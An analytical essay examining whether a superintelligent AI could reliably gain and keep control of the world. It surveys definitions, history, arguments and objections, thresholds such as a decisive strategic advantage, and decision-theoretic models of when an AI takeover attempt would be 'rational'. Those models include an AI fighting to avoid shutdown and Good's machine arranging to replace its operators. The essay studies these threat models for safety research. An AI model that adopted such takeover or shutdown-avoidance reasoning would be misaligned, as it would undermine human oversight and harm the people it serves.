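# Could a superintelligence reliably steer the world towards its values? The arguments and the proposed limits

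## What the claim says and where it came from

The claim is that a superintelligent AI system could reliably shape the world according to its values. Many accounts of catastrophic risk from AI depend on this claim. In these accounts, a system is far more capable than humanity and its aims conflict with human ones, so humanity loses. That conclusion follows only if the system could achieve its aims on the scale of the whole world.

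A superintelligence, in this sense, is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on virtually all cognitive tasks. Steering means choosing actions so that the world ends up in states the agent prefers. Steering is reliable if it succeeds with high probability, at world scale, and for as long as the agent's values require. That is a lot to pack into one word, and the claim is easier to judge as three statements:

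- A superintelligence could gain control of the world.
- It could do so reliably, so that an attempt would very probably succeed.
- It could then keep control and obtain what it values.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the next. Suppose the best available plan for a takeover (an AI system, or several acting together, gaining control of the world against the will of humans) has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. The whole plan then has about a 35% chance of working. A superintelligence with such a plan could gain control but would probably fail. A 35% chance would still be good reason for fear, so a possible takeover matters even if it isn't reliable. Gaining control also doesn't guarantee getting everything else the superintelligence wants. A ruler can lose power again, or can hold it securely and still want something that giving orders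 alone does not supply, such as a cure for ageing.

### How intelligent, and how powerful

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted by Wikipedia, defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. This definition specifies how broad the system's abilities must be but leaves fairly open how far they must exceed human abilities. It doesn't quantify "greatly", and the comparison could be with one gifted person or with a large institution.

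Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, set a stricter bar. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all of them. Programs that are superhuman in a single domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify. People become more capable as their tools improve, which complicates the comparison. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and handing it the task. The paper therefore compares an ASI with an imagined group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform that group and work perhaps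 ten times faster or more, so that a decade's work for an entire research field would take it a year at most. One ASI may consist of millions of copies running in parallel, so it need not be a single mind in any ordinary sense.

A superintelligence could be better than everyone and still not always win. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. He includes the second option because of games like tic-tac-toe, where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so even a superintelligence cannot beat a careful human. A task's skill ceiling is the best performance that any intelligence could reach on it. The ceiling is very low in tic-tac-toe, but it is much harder to say how high it is in war, politics or persuasion.

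These definitions all concern capability, which is what a system can do on a task. The claim concerns power, the ability to change one's environment, which also depends on resources, access and position. A brilliant general without an army has great capability but little power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book, attributes both to an early superintelligence, which it describes as having the "cognitive and physical means" to take over everything on Earth that it could use, people included. The definition of superintelligence covers only the cognitive means, so the physical means need a separate argument.

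A highly capable AI can also lack power if its ownership is divided. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to one chapter of the same book, describes an AI program whose copies are together worth more than the combined efforts of the rest of humanity. The program could still lack any strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies, which would then not act as a single actor.

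### Where the idea came from

The worry that machines could take control is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who expected machines to eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world". It also quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

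The statistician I. J. Good gave this expectation its best-known mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good considered the stakes real and urgent, though he expected some readers to find talk of them fanciful. An existing estimate put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good suggested valuing the machine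 at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but noted that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

Good's 1965 argument explains how machines could become much more capable than humans, but it barely addresses what such a machine could do to the world. Other writers of the period took up that question. Muehlhauser quotes a 1966 text by Cade, who argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly dominate the world. Other nations would then have to hand their own decisions to machines or submit to a nation that had, and eventually a single central authority would govern the whole Earth. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser also quotes, Good argued that operators could not count on switching a machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

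Most later writers use Bostrom's vocabulary. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The concept is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced only a few background conditions and stayed almost invisible in daily life.

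Bostrom thought a singleton could plausibly form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), because the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. He wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to prevent challenges from within. He called it an open question whether life originating on Earth would ever form a singleton, but thought it more likely than not.

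The book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. In Grace's summary, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project would gain such an advantage and, separately, whether it would use it to form a singleton. Whether a project gains the advantage depends on the gap between it and the next one. In the historical technology races Bostrom examines, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. Such a lead could be decisive if AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, but would matter much less if the transition took decades. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes the book's claim that, in the fast case, the front-runner could "parlay its lead into permanent control by disabling the competing projects".

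"Complete world domination" is hard to test for, and later writers have defined it more precisely in different ways. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents, so a leader that could neither find nor defend against a single missile submarine would not qualify. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, requires the ability to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own, reasoning that whoever can do this permanently will eventually dominate. Pimpale also requires a plausible political will to use the ability, whereas Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. By Pimpale's test, a weapon that kills nearly everyone might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

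The advantage also depends on everyone else's position. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So there may be no fixed level of intelligence at which control of the world becomes possible.

Much of the recent policy literature is about how a country could use a superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state could use a decisive strategic advantage to stop all other AI programs, by threat or by military action. In the claim about steering, the AI system itself is the actor, but both questions depend on what superior intelligence can do against opponents who resist.

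Much depends on this premise, but it has often escaped close examination. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, restates the argument of his 2014 book as a series of propositions. The first is that a system with sufficient intelligence relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage and will determine the fate of the world. The critique declares the nuances of that proposition beyond its scope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed what such an advantage would look like, and what level of intelligence it would take, among the questions for researchers to answer.

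### Steering, and why the values are taken as given

The current use of the word "steering" comes largely from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a companion page to the book, defines intelligence by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as anything that turns other kinds of energy into motion. The page divides that work into prediction and steering.

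Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and it can be scored objectively. A forecaster's score can be the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the average score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals *p*. Honest and accurate forecasts score highest, so good predictors who start from the same information tend towards the same predictions.

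Agents that get better at steering need not converge on the same goal, because skill at steering doesn't determine the goal. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may want opposite things. The chess program Stockfish is the standard small example of reliable steering. Whatever a human opponent tries, short of turning the program off, the game ends with Stockfish checkmating them. The claim examined here is that a superintelligence could do something comparable with the world, where its opponents are not limited to legal moves.

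One can ask how well a system steers the world without asking what it values. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare and one indifferent to it would both need to be able to get what they want, so the values can be taken as given. How likely a superintelligence is to have bad values is a separate question with its own large literature. The values still matter in one respect, because some require more control than others. A system that wants a single event to happen next year needs far less control, for far less time, than one that wants to settle how the Earth looks in a million years.

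### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so we cannot observe whether one could steer the world. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the uncertainty. The first is to extrapolate from present systems and trends, though a superintelligence may turn out to be very different from the extrapolation. The second is to start from the mathematical theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, and real systems can only approximate it. The theoretical approach does establish that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Signals cannot travel faster than light, many experiments cannot be sped up, and moving matter takes energy. But Genewein and colleagues concede that it is not easy to determine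 from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Other evidence has to fill the gap, and it consists of reasoning that is only as reliable as its premises. The most abstract evidence includes conceptual arguments that greater intelligence brings control, and analyses of how large an advantage would have to be before armed rivals could no longer resist. Theorems and results from physics limit what any agent could predict or control. Arguments about lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions stays in control for a very long time, bear on whether a takeover would last. Work on scientific method and engineering bears on how much a mind could discover without experiments, and growth models are used to estimate how fast a lead in AI could become physical power.

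Experiments and history provide real observations, but not of superintelligences. Researchers have studied games in which the stronger player starts with less, and have measured how well people and AI systems persuade others and forecast events. History includes cases of small groups gaining control of much larger populations. Scenario studies of war and extinction, and surveys of expert forecasts, deal with AI but again rely on judgement. The most direct evidence comes from deployed AI agents, which act in the real world with real access but are not yet superintelligent.

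## Conceptual arguments that greater intelligence brings control

The most familiar argument compares species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide what happens to chimpanzees. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, attributes this to intelligence and adds that humans would win even if the world's chimpanzees united against an equal number of people. Set out in steps, the argument is:

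1. Humans control what happens to chimpanzees.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than humans by a similar margin or a larger one.
4. So a superintelligence would control what happens to humans.

The first step is true, but the control it describes is rough. Humans have destroyed much of the chimpanzees' habitat, mostly without meaning to, which shows great power but little steering. People have also tried for centuries to get rid of rats and mosquitoes and still haven't succeeded, because these animals breed fast and live almost everywhere. Even a very large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee that the more intelligent species gets everything it wants.

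The second step depends on what "intelligence" means. AISafety.info counts any trait that goes into making effective decisions. That makes the second step easy to accept but the third much harder, because an AI system could be excellent at science and still lack some of those traits. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes using a similarly broad definition, the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and being asked whether it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence is defined this broadly, it more or less has to bring control, and the open question is whether an AI system would be intelligent in that sense.

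### Does power come from intelligence or from technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second step in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think the debate should be about power instead of intelligence, and that human power comes from technology. Modern people differ little biologically from distant ancestors who had no comparable control over nature. The differences that matter are in knowledge and tools. In a sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

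Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop greater capability from leading to power, which would in turn lead to loss of control. They propose ordinary engineering measures, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, or stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

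The usual reply is that technology is a product of intelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to the essay, asks how else people could have developed it. Chimpanzees have existed for as long as humans and have not built steam engines. This reply is compatible with the objection, because intelligence made technology possible, but turning it into power still took a great many people a very long time. An AI system would not have to repeat that history, since it could start from everything people have written down. It would still need laboratories, factories and money, all of which already belong to someone. The species argument therefore survives the objection, but it needs the added premise that the AI system can get access to the resources it needs to act.

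People may simply grant that access. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander argues that slow adoption by the wider economy matters little if AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt AI quickly. He also doubts that ordinary safeguards would hold against a very capable adversary, since good passwords stop common criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. The warning is fair, but Mossad is formidable partly because a state pays for it and supplies its agents, and an AI system would have to find equivalents.

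Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim that is harder to defend, that it isn't useful to call AI more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that this is true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement on the human side. Its example is chess. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and maintained for years that they could beat the best computer alone. From about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where they think machines win through speed, but regard chess as unusual. The 2026 response offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample, where human accuracy had levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

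Another, simpler problem with treating humans and their AI systems as one unit is that it assumes the AI is helping. In a takeover attempt, the most capable system would be working against humans. People would have to rely on other systems, which might be weaker or also untrustworthy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the third step of the species argument, because they do not think intelligence can be placed on a single scale, least of all across species. Alexander answers with a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either (a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is hard to rank against a person), but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent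 than a tree shrew. This seems right for extreme cases, and a superintelligence is one by definition. But it shows only that one mind can be more intelligent than another, and it is still unknown how much control a gap of a given size would bring.

### Why the cleverest people rarely rule

The most intelligent people are mostly not in charge, as the programmer Maciej Cegłowski observed in 2016, though one would expect them to be if intelligence brought power. Patel suggests that extreme power may correlate less with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. Games such as Go and Diplomacy reward clever strategy, but political power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine,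 died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in normal commercial ways, and thinks this more likely than one AI system outthinking everybody.

One reply is that all humans fall within a narrow range of intelligence, and a weak correlation within that range is a poor guide to what happens far outside it. Height may barely predict which professional basketball player is best, but nobody a metre tall plays professionally. The gap between a superintelligence and any human would be far larger than the gaps among humans. The statistical point is sound, but it only removes evidence against the claim that greater intelligence brings control, since there are no cases from outside the human range that could support the claim.

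*AI is Not Normal Technology* instead replies that powerful people do acquire intelligence. They cannot make themselves cleverer, so they hire clever people, such as physicists. But the physicists remain employees. Although those who built the atomic bomb had the rarer skill, politicians decided how to use it.

Patel objects only that training AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding does little to produce a politician's skills and drives. Patel grants that a digital mind could have them. A superintelligence as defined earlier would have the political skill, because it outperforms people on virtually all cognitive tasks. One reader of Patel's essay imagined thousands of cooperating copies, each combining a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people. These copies would still lack authority, which other people have to grant, so they would have to win it,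 buy it or manage without it.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People who doubt the claim often ask exactly how an AI system would take control, and the chess comparison is a response to this. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that ordinary players can easily predict that Stockfish will win, even though they would have to play as well as it does to predict its moves. By analogy, people could predict that a superintelligence's plan would succeed without being able to foresee the plan itself.

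This combination is possible, even though the moves determine the result, because someone may know all the rules of chess without knowing most of their consequences. A surprising move by a stronger player is evidence of a consequence that the weaker player had missed. *The Problem*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that Stockfish always keeps the same aim but changes its tactics freely. If an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another, so its opponents can predict the result but not the moves that lead to it.

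The comparison with Stockfish does answer the challenge, because being unable to describe how a stronger opponent would win is no reason to think it would lose. It is much weaker as evidence that a superintelligence would win, because people's confidence in Stockfish comes from facts about chess. Stockfish has a long record of beating humans, both sides start with equal forces, and the game leaves a lot of room for play above the human level. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer in tic-tac-toe, and if Stockfish started without some of its pieces, the result would depend on how many were missing. The comparison assumes that the world is enough like chess, which is the point in dispute.

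### Measuring steering in bits

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to put a number on steering. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from an agent's preference ordering, a ranking of all possible outcomes from best to worst. One then counts how many outcomes are at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one it reached. The fewer there are, the smaller the target it hit. A logarithm turns the fraction into bits:

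bits of steering = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose an agent gets its favourite of 1,024 possible outcomes. Only 1/1,024 of the outcomes are at least that good, so the score is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The score rises by one bit each time the fraction halves.

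Luck can also produce a score. If all outcomes are equally likely, a random choice scores *k* bits or more with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, and the average score is about 1.4 bits when there are many outcomes. A score of 2 bits is therefore weak evidence of steering, whereas a score of 30 bits or more would happen by chance only about once in a billion tries.

The score depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose a heater brings a room to exactly the temperature its owner wants. It scores 5 bits if the possible outcomes are 32 whole-degree temperatures, but only 1 bit if they are "comfortable" and "uncomfortable". One can choose a sensible list of outcomes for a room, but there is no agreed list of the possible states of the world, so there is no agreed number of bits for taking over the world.

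Simple counting also credits an agent with outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as tomorrow's sunrise if the agent wants the sun to rise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a default distribution in its general set-up, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The agent gets almost no credit for the sunrise when measured against this baseline. For a superintelligence, the baseline would have to describe how history would go without it, which is hard to estimate.

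The formula doesn't include the resources an agent uses. A burglar who knows a safe's four-digit code and one who tries all 10,000 combinations both score about 13.3 bits for opening it. In a discussion titled *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied to this objection that the measure already covers resources such as computing time and memory implicitly. That is true if using them makes the final outcome worse by the agent's own ranking, as when a system wastes time it needed for something else. But the measure doesn't adjust for what the agent had at the start, so a president and a hermit with the same abilities and the same wishes for their country would get very different scores.

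In the terms used earlier, the number of bits measures power more than capability. It gives a clear meaning to the claim that one agent steers the world more than another, but it cannot show that greater intelligence was the cause. It also doesn't measure reliability, because it describes a single past outcome, and a lottery winner who scores 24 bits may never win again.

### How much is left to find

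The argument from the space of strategies is that humans have examined few of the vast number of possible plans. A more intelligent searcher would find effective plans that people have missed, and some of those would lead to control. AISafety.info acknowledges that this argument works only if the space is large and complex. It lists some of the routes a superintelligence could combine, including making money in financial markets, persuading or paying people, breaking into computers and inventing weapons. It notes that Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, made billions without needing to appear in person.

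There is good evidence that people miss a lot. Genewein and colleagues list recent feats of AI systems, including one in which a system autonomously found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Programmers had been reading that code for decades. Each vulnerability could let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control over it. But the AI system also checked the flaws and drafted repairs, so this kind of search helps defenders too. Exploiting a flaw is also only one step in a plan, and most of the other steps would be outside computers.

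The evidence from exceptional people is weaker. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, an online essay, collects feats that seem impossible until someone performs them. The drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran an empire from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering over the phone. Commenters on the essay objected that Guzmán had connections, suitcases of cash for bribes, and a brother running the business outside, and that the robbers may have been persuaded only to do what was best for them. On this reading, the two cases most relevant to control depended more on resources and circumstances than on intelligence.

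In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) objects that the number of possible sequences of events grows so fast that a computer made of every particle in the universe could not examine them all. An AI system that set out to eliminate every obstacle to its goal would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs. Each remedy would also cause new problems, as when replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust.

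This objection shows that no agent can find the perfect plan, but an agent can win without one. Chess has too many possible games to search in full, yet Stockfish beats people by examining only promising lines. Some humans have conquered empires without being able to list every obstacle. Heylighen thinks that today's language models avoid the problem by learning from human texts what is relevant. The objection therefore applies to systems that must evaluate everything, which a superintelligence need not do.

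Heylighen's more serious objection is that more computation helps a great deal with well-structured problems, such as proving theorems or playing chess, but less with societies, markets and the weather, where chance, missing information and constant novelty limit what anyone can infer. Heylighen expects additional reasoning about these to bring diminishing returns because there is "no unlimited supply of reliable information" to reason from. The paper reports no new measurements. It relies partly on Narayanan and Kapoor and partly on a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents with plenty of computing power still did much worse than people on open-ended research questions.

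Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "irreducible error" for the part of a task that comes down to chance, and they think humans are already close to that limit in many areas. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In slides that share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into limits of computation, as in chess, intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A faster mind helps most with limits of computation, but Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess".

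Alexander agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason for them to lie at the human level. The best performer in a city usually surpasses the best in a village, and better tools improve performance further. In forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" outdid earlier experts, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in their guide that they never meant that the limit was fixed. Better data and tools can improve forecasts, but the people in their comparison would have those tools too. They think the computation is simple enough for a good team to extract nearly all the useful information from the available data.

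Neither side can settle this by argument, and the answer probably differs between routes to control. A plan that depends on predicting how an election or a war will go is subject to Heylighen's limit. Breaking into computers is much more like the structured problems where extra reasoning helps, and designing a weapon is partly like them. A superintelligence could favour the routes where its advantage is greatest, but it could not avoid the others entirely, because any plan for controlling the world eventually has to deal with how people respond.

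### Speed, memory and copying

Another argument is that digital hardware gives AI advantages over brains that do not depend on any new insight into intelligence, so a system that matched the best humans in every skill would already exceed them overall. MIRI notes that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that computers can have far more working memory and storage. Engineers can often give an AI system ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. MIRI also cites the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training, without studying any human games.

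Copying may matter more than speed. A surgeon's skill takes many years to acquire and is lost when the surgeon dies. An AI system's skill is stored in a file, so once one copy learns something, its developers can give that ability to every copy. A reader of Patel's essay concluded that a single human on the savannah is not very powerful, but a single AI system is already a collective because it can duplicate itself and pass on memories.

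The ten-million-fold difference in switching speed doesn't imply an equal difference in thinking speed, because a neuron and a transistor do different amounts of work and a large model performs billions of operations to produce one word. Narayanan and Kapoor add that speed is irrelevant to most tasks. Where people do need superhuman reaction times, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build a narrow automatic tool and keep charge of the rest. But a reactor doesn't adapt to beat its operators. In a contest, the faster side can revise its plan several times while the slower side is still deciding what to do, although it still has to wait for physical processes such as shipping, construction and biological growth.

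However, copies with identical training will tend to make the same mistakes, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. A large group of different people is less likely to fail all at once.

### Strength in numbers

The last argument, made by Holden Karnofsky in 2022, is that AI systems would not have to be smarter than people to defeat them. A very large number of systems with roughly human abilities, acting together, could be enough. Because no system has to outperform a capable person at anything, the argument avoids the dispute over whether humans are near the limit on most tasks.

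The number of AI systems that could run depends on computing power. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on computation grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation a task requires to about a third. Genewein and colleagues multiply these trends to get roughly tenfold growth a year, or ten billion times in a decade. For every AI system running today, there could then be ten billion, more than one for each person on Earth. Even if spending didn't grow, they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

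Genewein and colleagues mention several ways these extrapolations could fail. The trends may slow down, more advanced systems may each need far more computation, and developers may use much of the new capacity for research instead of running more copies. But even if the ten-year growth were a thousand times smaller than projected, there could still be ten million systems for every one running today.

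A large population of copies would not necessarily be united. They might work for rival owners, as in Grace's example, or on separate tasks their users had given them. To take control, they would have to share an aim that conflicts with human aims and coordinate without people noticing in time. They would also be running in data centres that humans own, power and can switch off.

States already combine millions of human minds, and some have armies and nuclear weapons, but none has gained control of all the others. To do so, a population of human-level AI systems would have to be much larger, better coordinated or better equipped than any state, and it would begin without territory or weapons of its own.

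## How large an advantage would have to be

One way to estimate how large a lead an AI system would need is to compare its output with the rest of the world's. Participants in Grace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, because the team could steal what others produce or target only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output ($10 trillion, compared with about $80 trillion a year), and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to steal the world's resources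 without serious repercussions.

Output alone therefore doesn't settle the matter, and most writers define the necessary lead by what it would allow its owner to do.

### Domination, catastrophe and vulnerability

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is enough for complete world domination. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala counts as catastrophic anything that does serious damage worldwide and kills at least ten million people. An AI system could reach this level without being superintelligent if it were good enough at one crucial thing, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. How good it would have to be depends on the world's defences. Whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal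 could already start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. But a system could have the power to kill ten million people and still be unable to steer the world or achieve any of its goals.

Pimpale's test is that an actor be able and plausibly willing to halt every rival's progress while continuing its own. An actor could meet this test without a war. For example, a treaty that created a single international AI project and punished countries for leaving would allow the countries leading it to pass. Pimpale also distinguishes capabilities that still work when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only in secret, such as a hidden swarm of drones. An AI system plotting against its owners would mostly have the secret kind. It couldn't threaten to use them without revealing them, so it would have to actually use them.

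The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* identifies a stronger condition behind the classic arguments about AI risk, which assume a system that could take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different methods. If success is nearly certain, Carlsmith explains, the system can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many methods, it can choose one that avoids whatever its training has made it averse to, such as lying or killing. This condition is the only threshold that explicitly requires reliability.

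Carlsmith's wider term, "global vulnerability", covers any situation in which people keep control only because their AI systems choose not to seek power, or because active efforts to restrict those systems succeed. The systems need only a non-trivial chance of taking over, and there may be many of them, working together or separately. Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. But Carlsmith doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already be helping to guard the superintelligence. Global vulnerability looks much harder to avoid, since those weaker systems might join an attempt to take over.

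*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that as companies and governments give AI systems more access and permissions, society will reach a similar "state of vulnerability". The report says a malfunction alone could then trigger a disaster, without any AI steering events.

A system with a 10% chance of taking over would make the world vulnerable in Carlsmith's sense, but would fall far short of the stronger condition. Whether it would try depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

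### When an attempt would be rational

Let W be the value to the system of winning, F the value of trying and failing, and C the value of cooperating instead. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth *p*W + (1 − *p*)F on average. This is more than C when

*p* > (C − F) ÷ (W − F)

If winning is worth 1 to the system (W = 1), failure is worth 0 (F = 0) and cooperation is worth 0.1 (C = 0.1), any chance of success above 10% justifies an attempt. If C is 0.9 instead, the chance must exceed 90%. A worse failure also raises the required chance. With C = 0.1 and F = −1, it must exceed 55%.

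Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made an early version of this comparison. A system that is unlikely to win is less dangerous both because it would probably lose and because it has less reason to try. In a related objection, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2023 that toddlers and toads would also be better placed to achieve their goals with more power and resources, but it doesn't follow that they will try to disempower humanity.

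Carlsmith's examples show how much the rationality of attempting a takeover depends on the three values. Bostrom imagined an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check repeatedly that it has done so. If it is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, C is 0.999, and even a 1% risk of a failed takeover that destroys the paperclip makes the attempt irrational. W also has to be the value of the victory actually available. Someone might want a flourishing kingdom but not one they could conquer only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland.

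The threat of being switched off lowers the value of cooperating. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns one unit of reward at each time step and values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If nobody ever shuts it down, cooperating is worth 100 units. With a 1% chance of shutdown at every step, cooperating is worth about 50. Seizing control immediately is worth 99 units minus whatever the system loses in the fight, so it gains by fighting unless that means losing about 49 units or more.

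Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds, although the chance of success is what is in question. The formula above can include that chance. Suppose the fight does not itself reduce the system's payoff, but failure means shutdown and is worth nothing. The system then needs about a 51% chance of success (50.25 ÷ 99) for fighting to be the better choice. If the risk of shutdown is 10% per step, cooperating is worth only about 9 units, and a chance of a little over 9% is enough.

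### Trade instead of takeover

The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a powerful AI system might do better by trading than by taking over. He thinks this could be true even of a system strong enough to take over easily: "A takeover can be both possible and easy without being rational." In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, Barnett imagines a system that wants paperclips. It could sell its services, grow rich legally and buy a huge number of paperclips. A war would waste resources, people and other AI systems would resist, and the losers could be shut down.

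In the formula, an easier takeover raises *p*, but no chance of success makes war the better choice if C is larger than W. Suppose trade would give the system 98% of what it wants, while winning a war would give it 97% because of the damage. It should then trade even if victory is certain. Barnett adds that the advantage of takeover over compromise can shrink as takeover becomes easier.

One commenter replied that Carlsmith's condition already accounts for the losses and risks of fighting, because a takeover that involves a destructive and risky war isn't very easy. But this reply doesn't address C, since even a certain victory without losses would gain the system nothing if it could get just as much without taking over.

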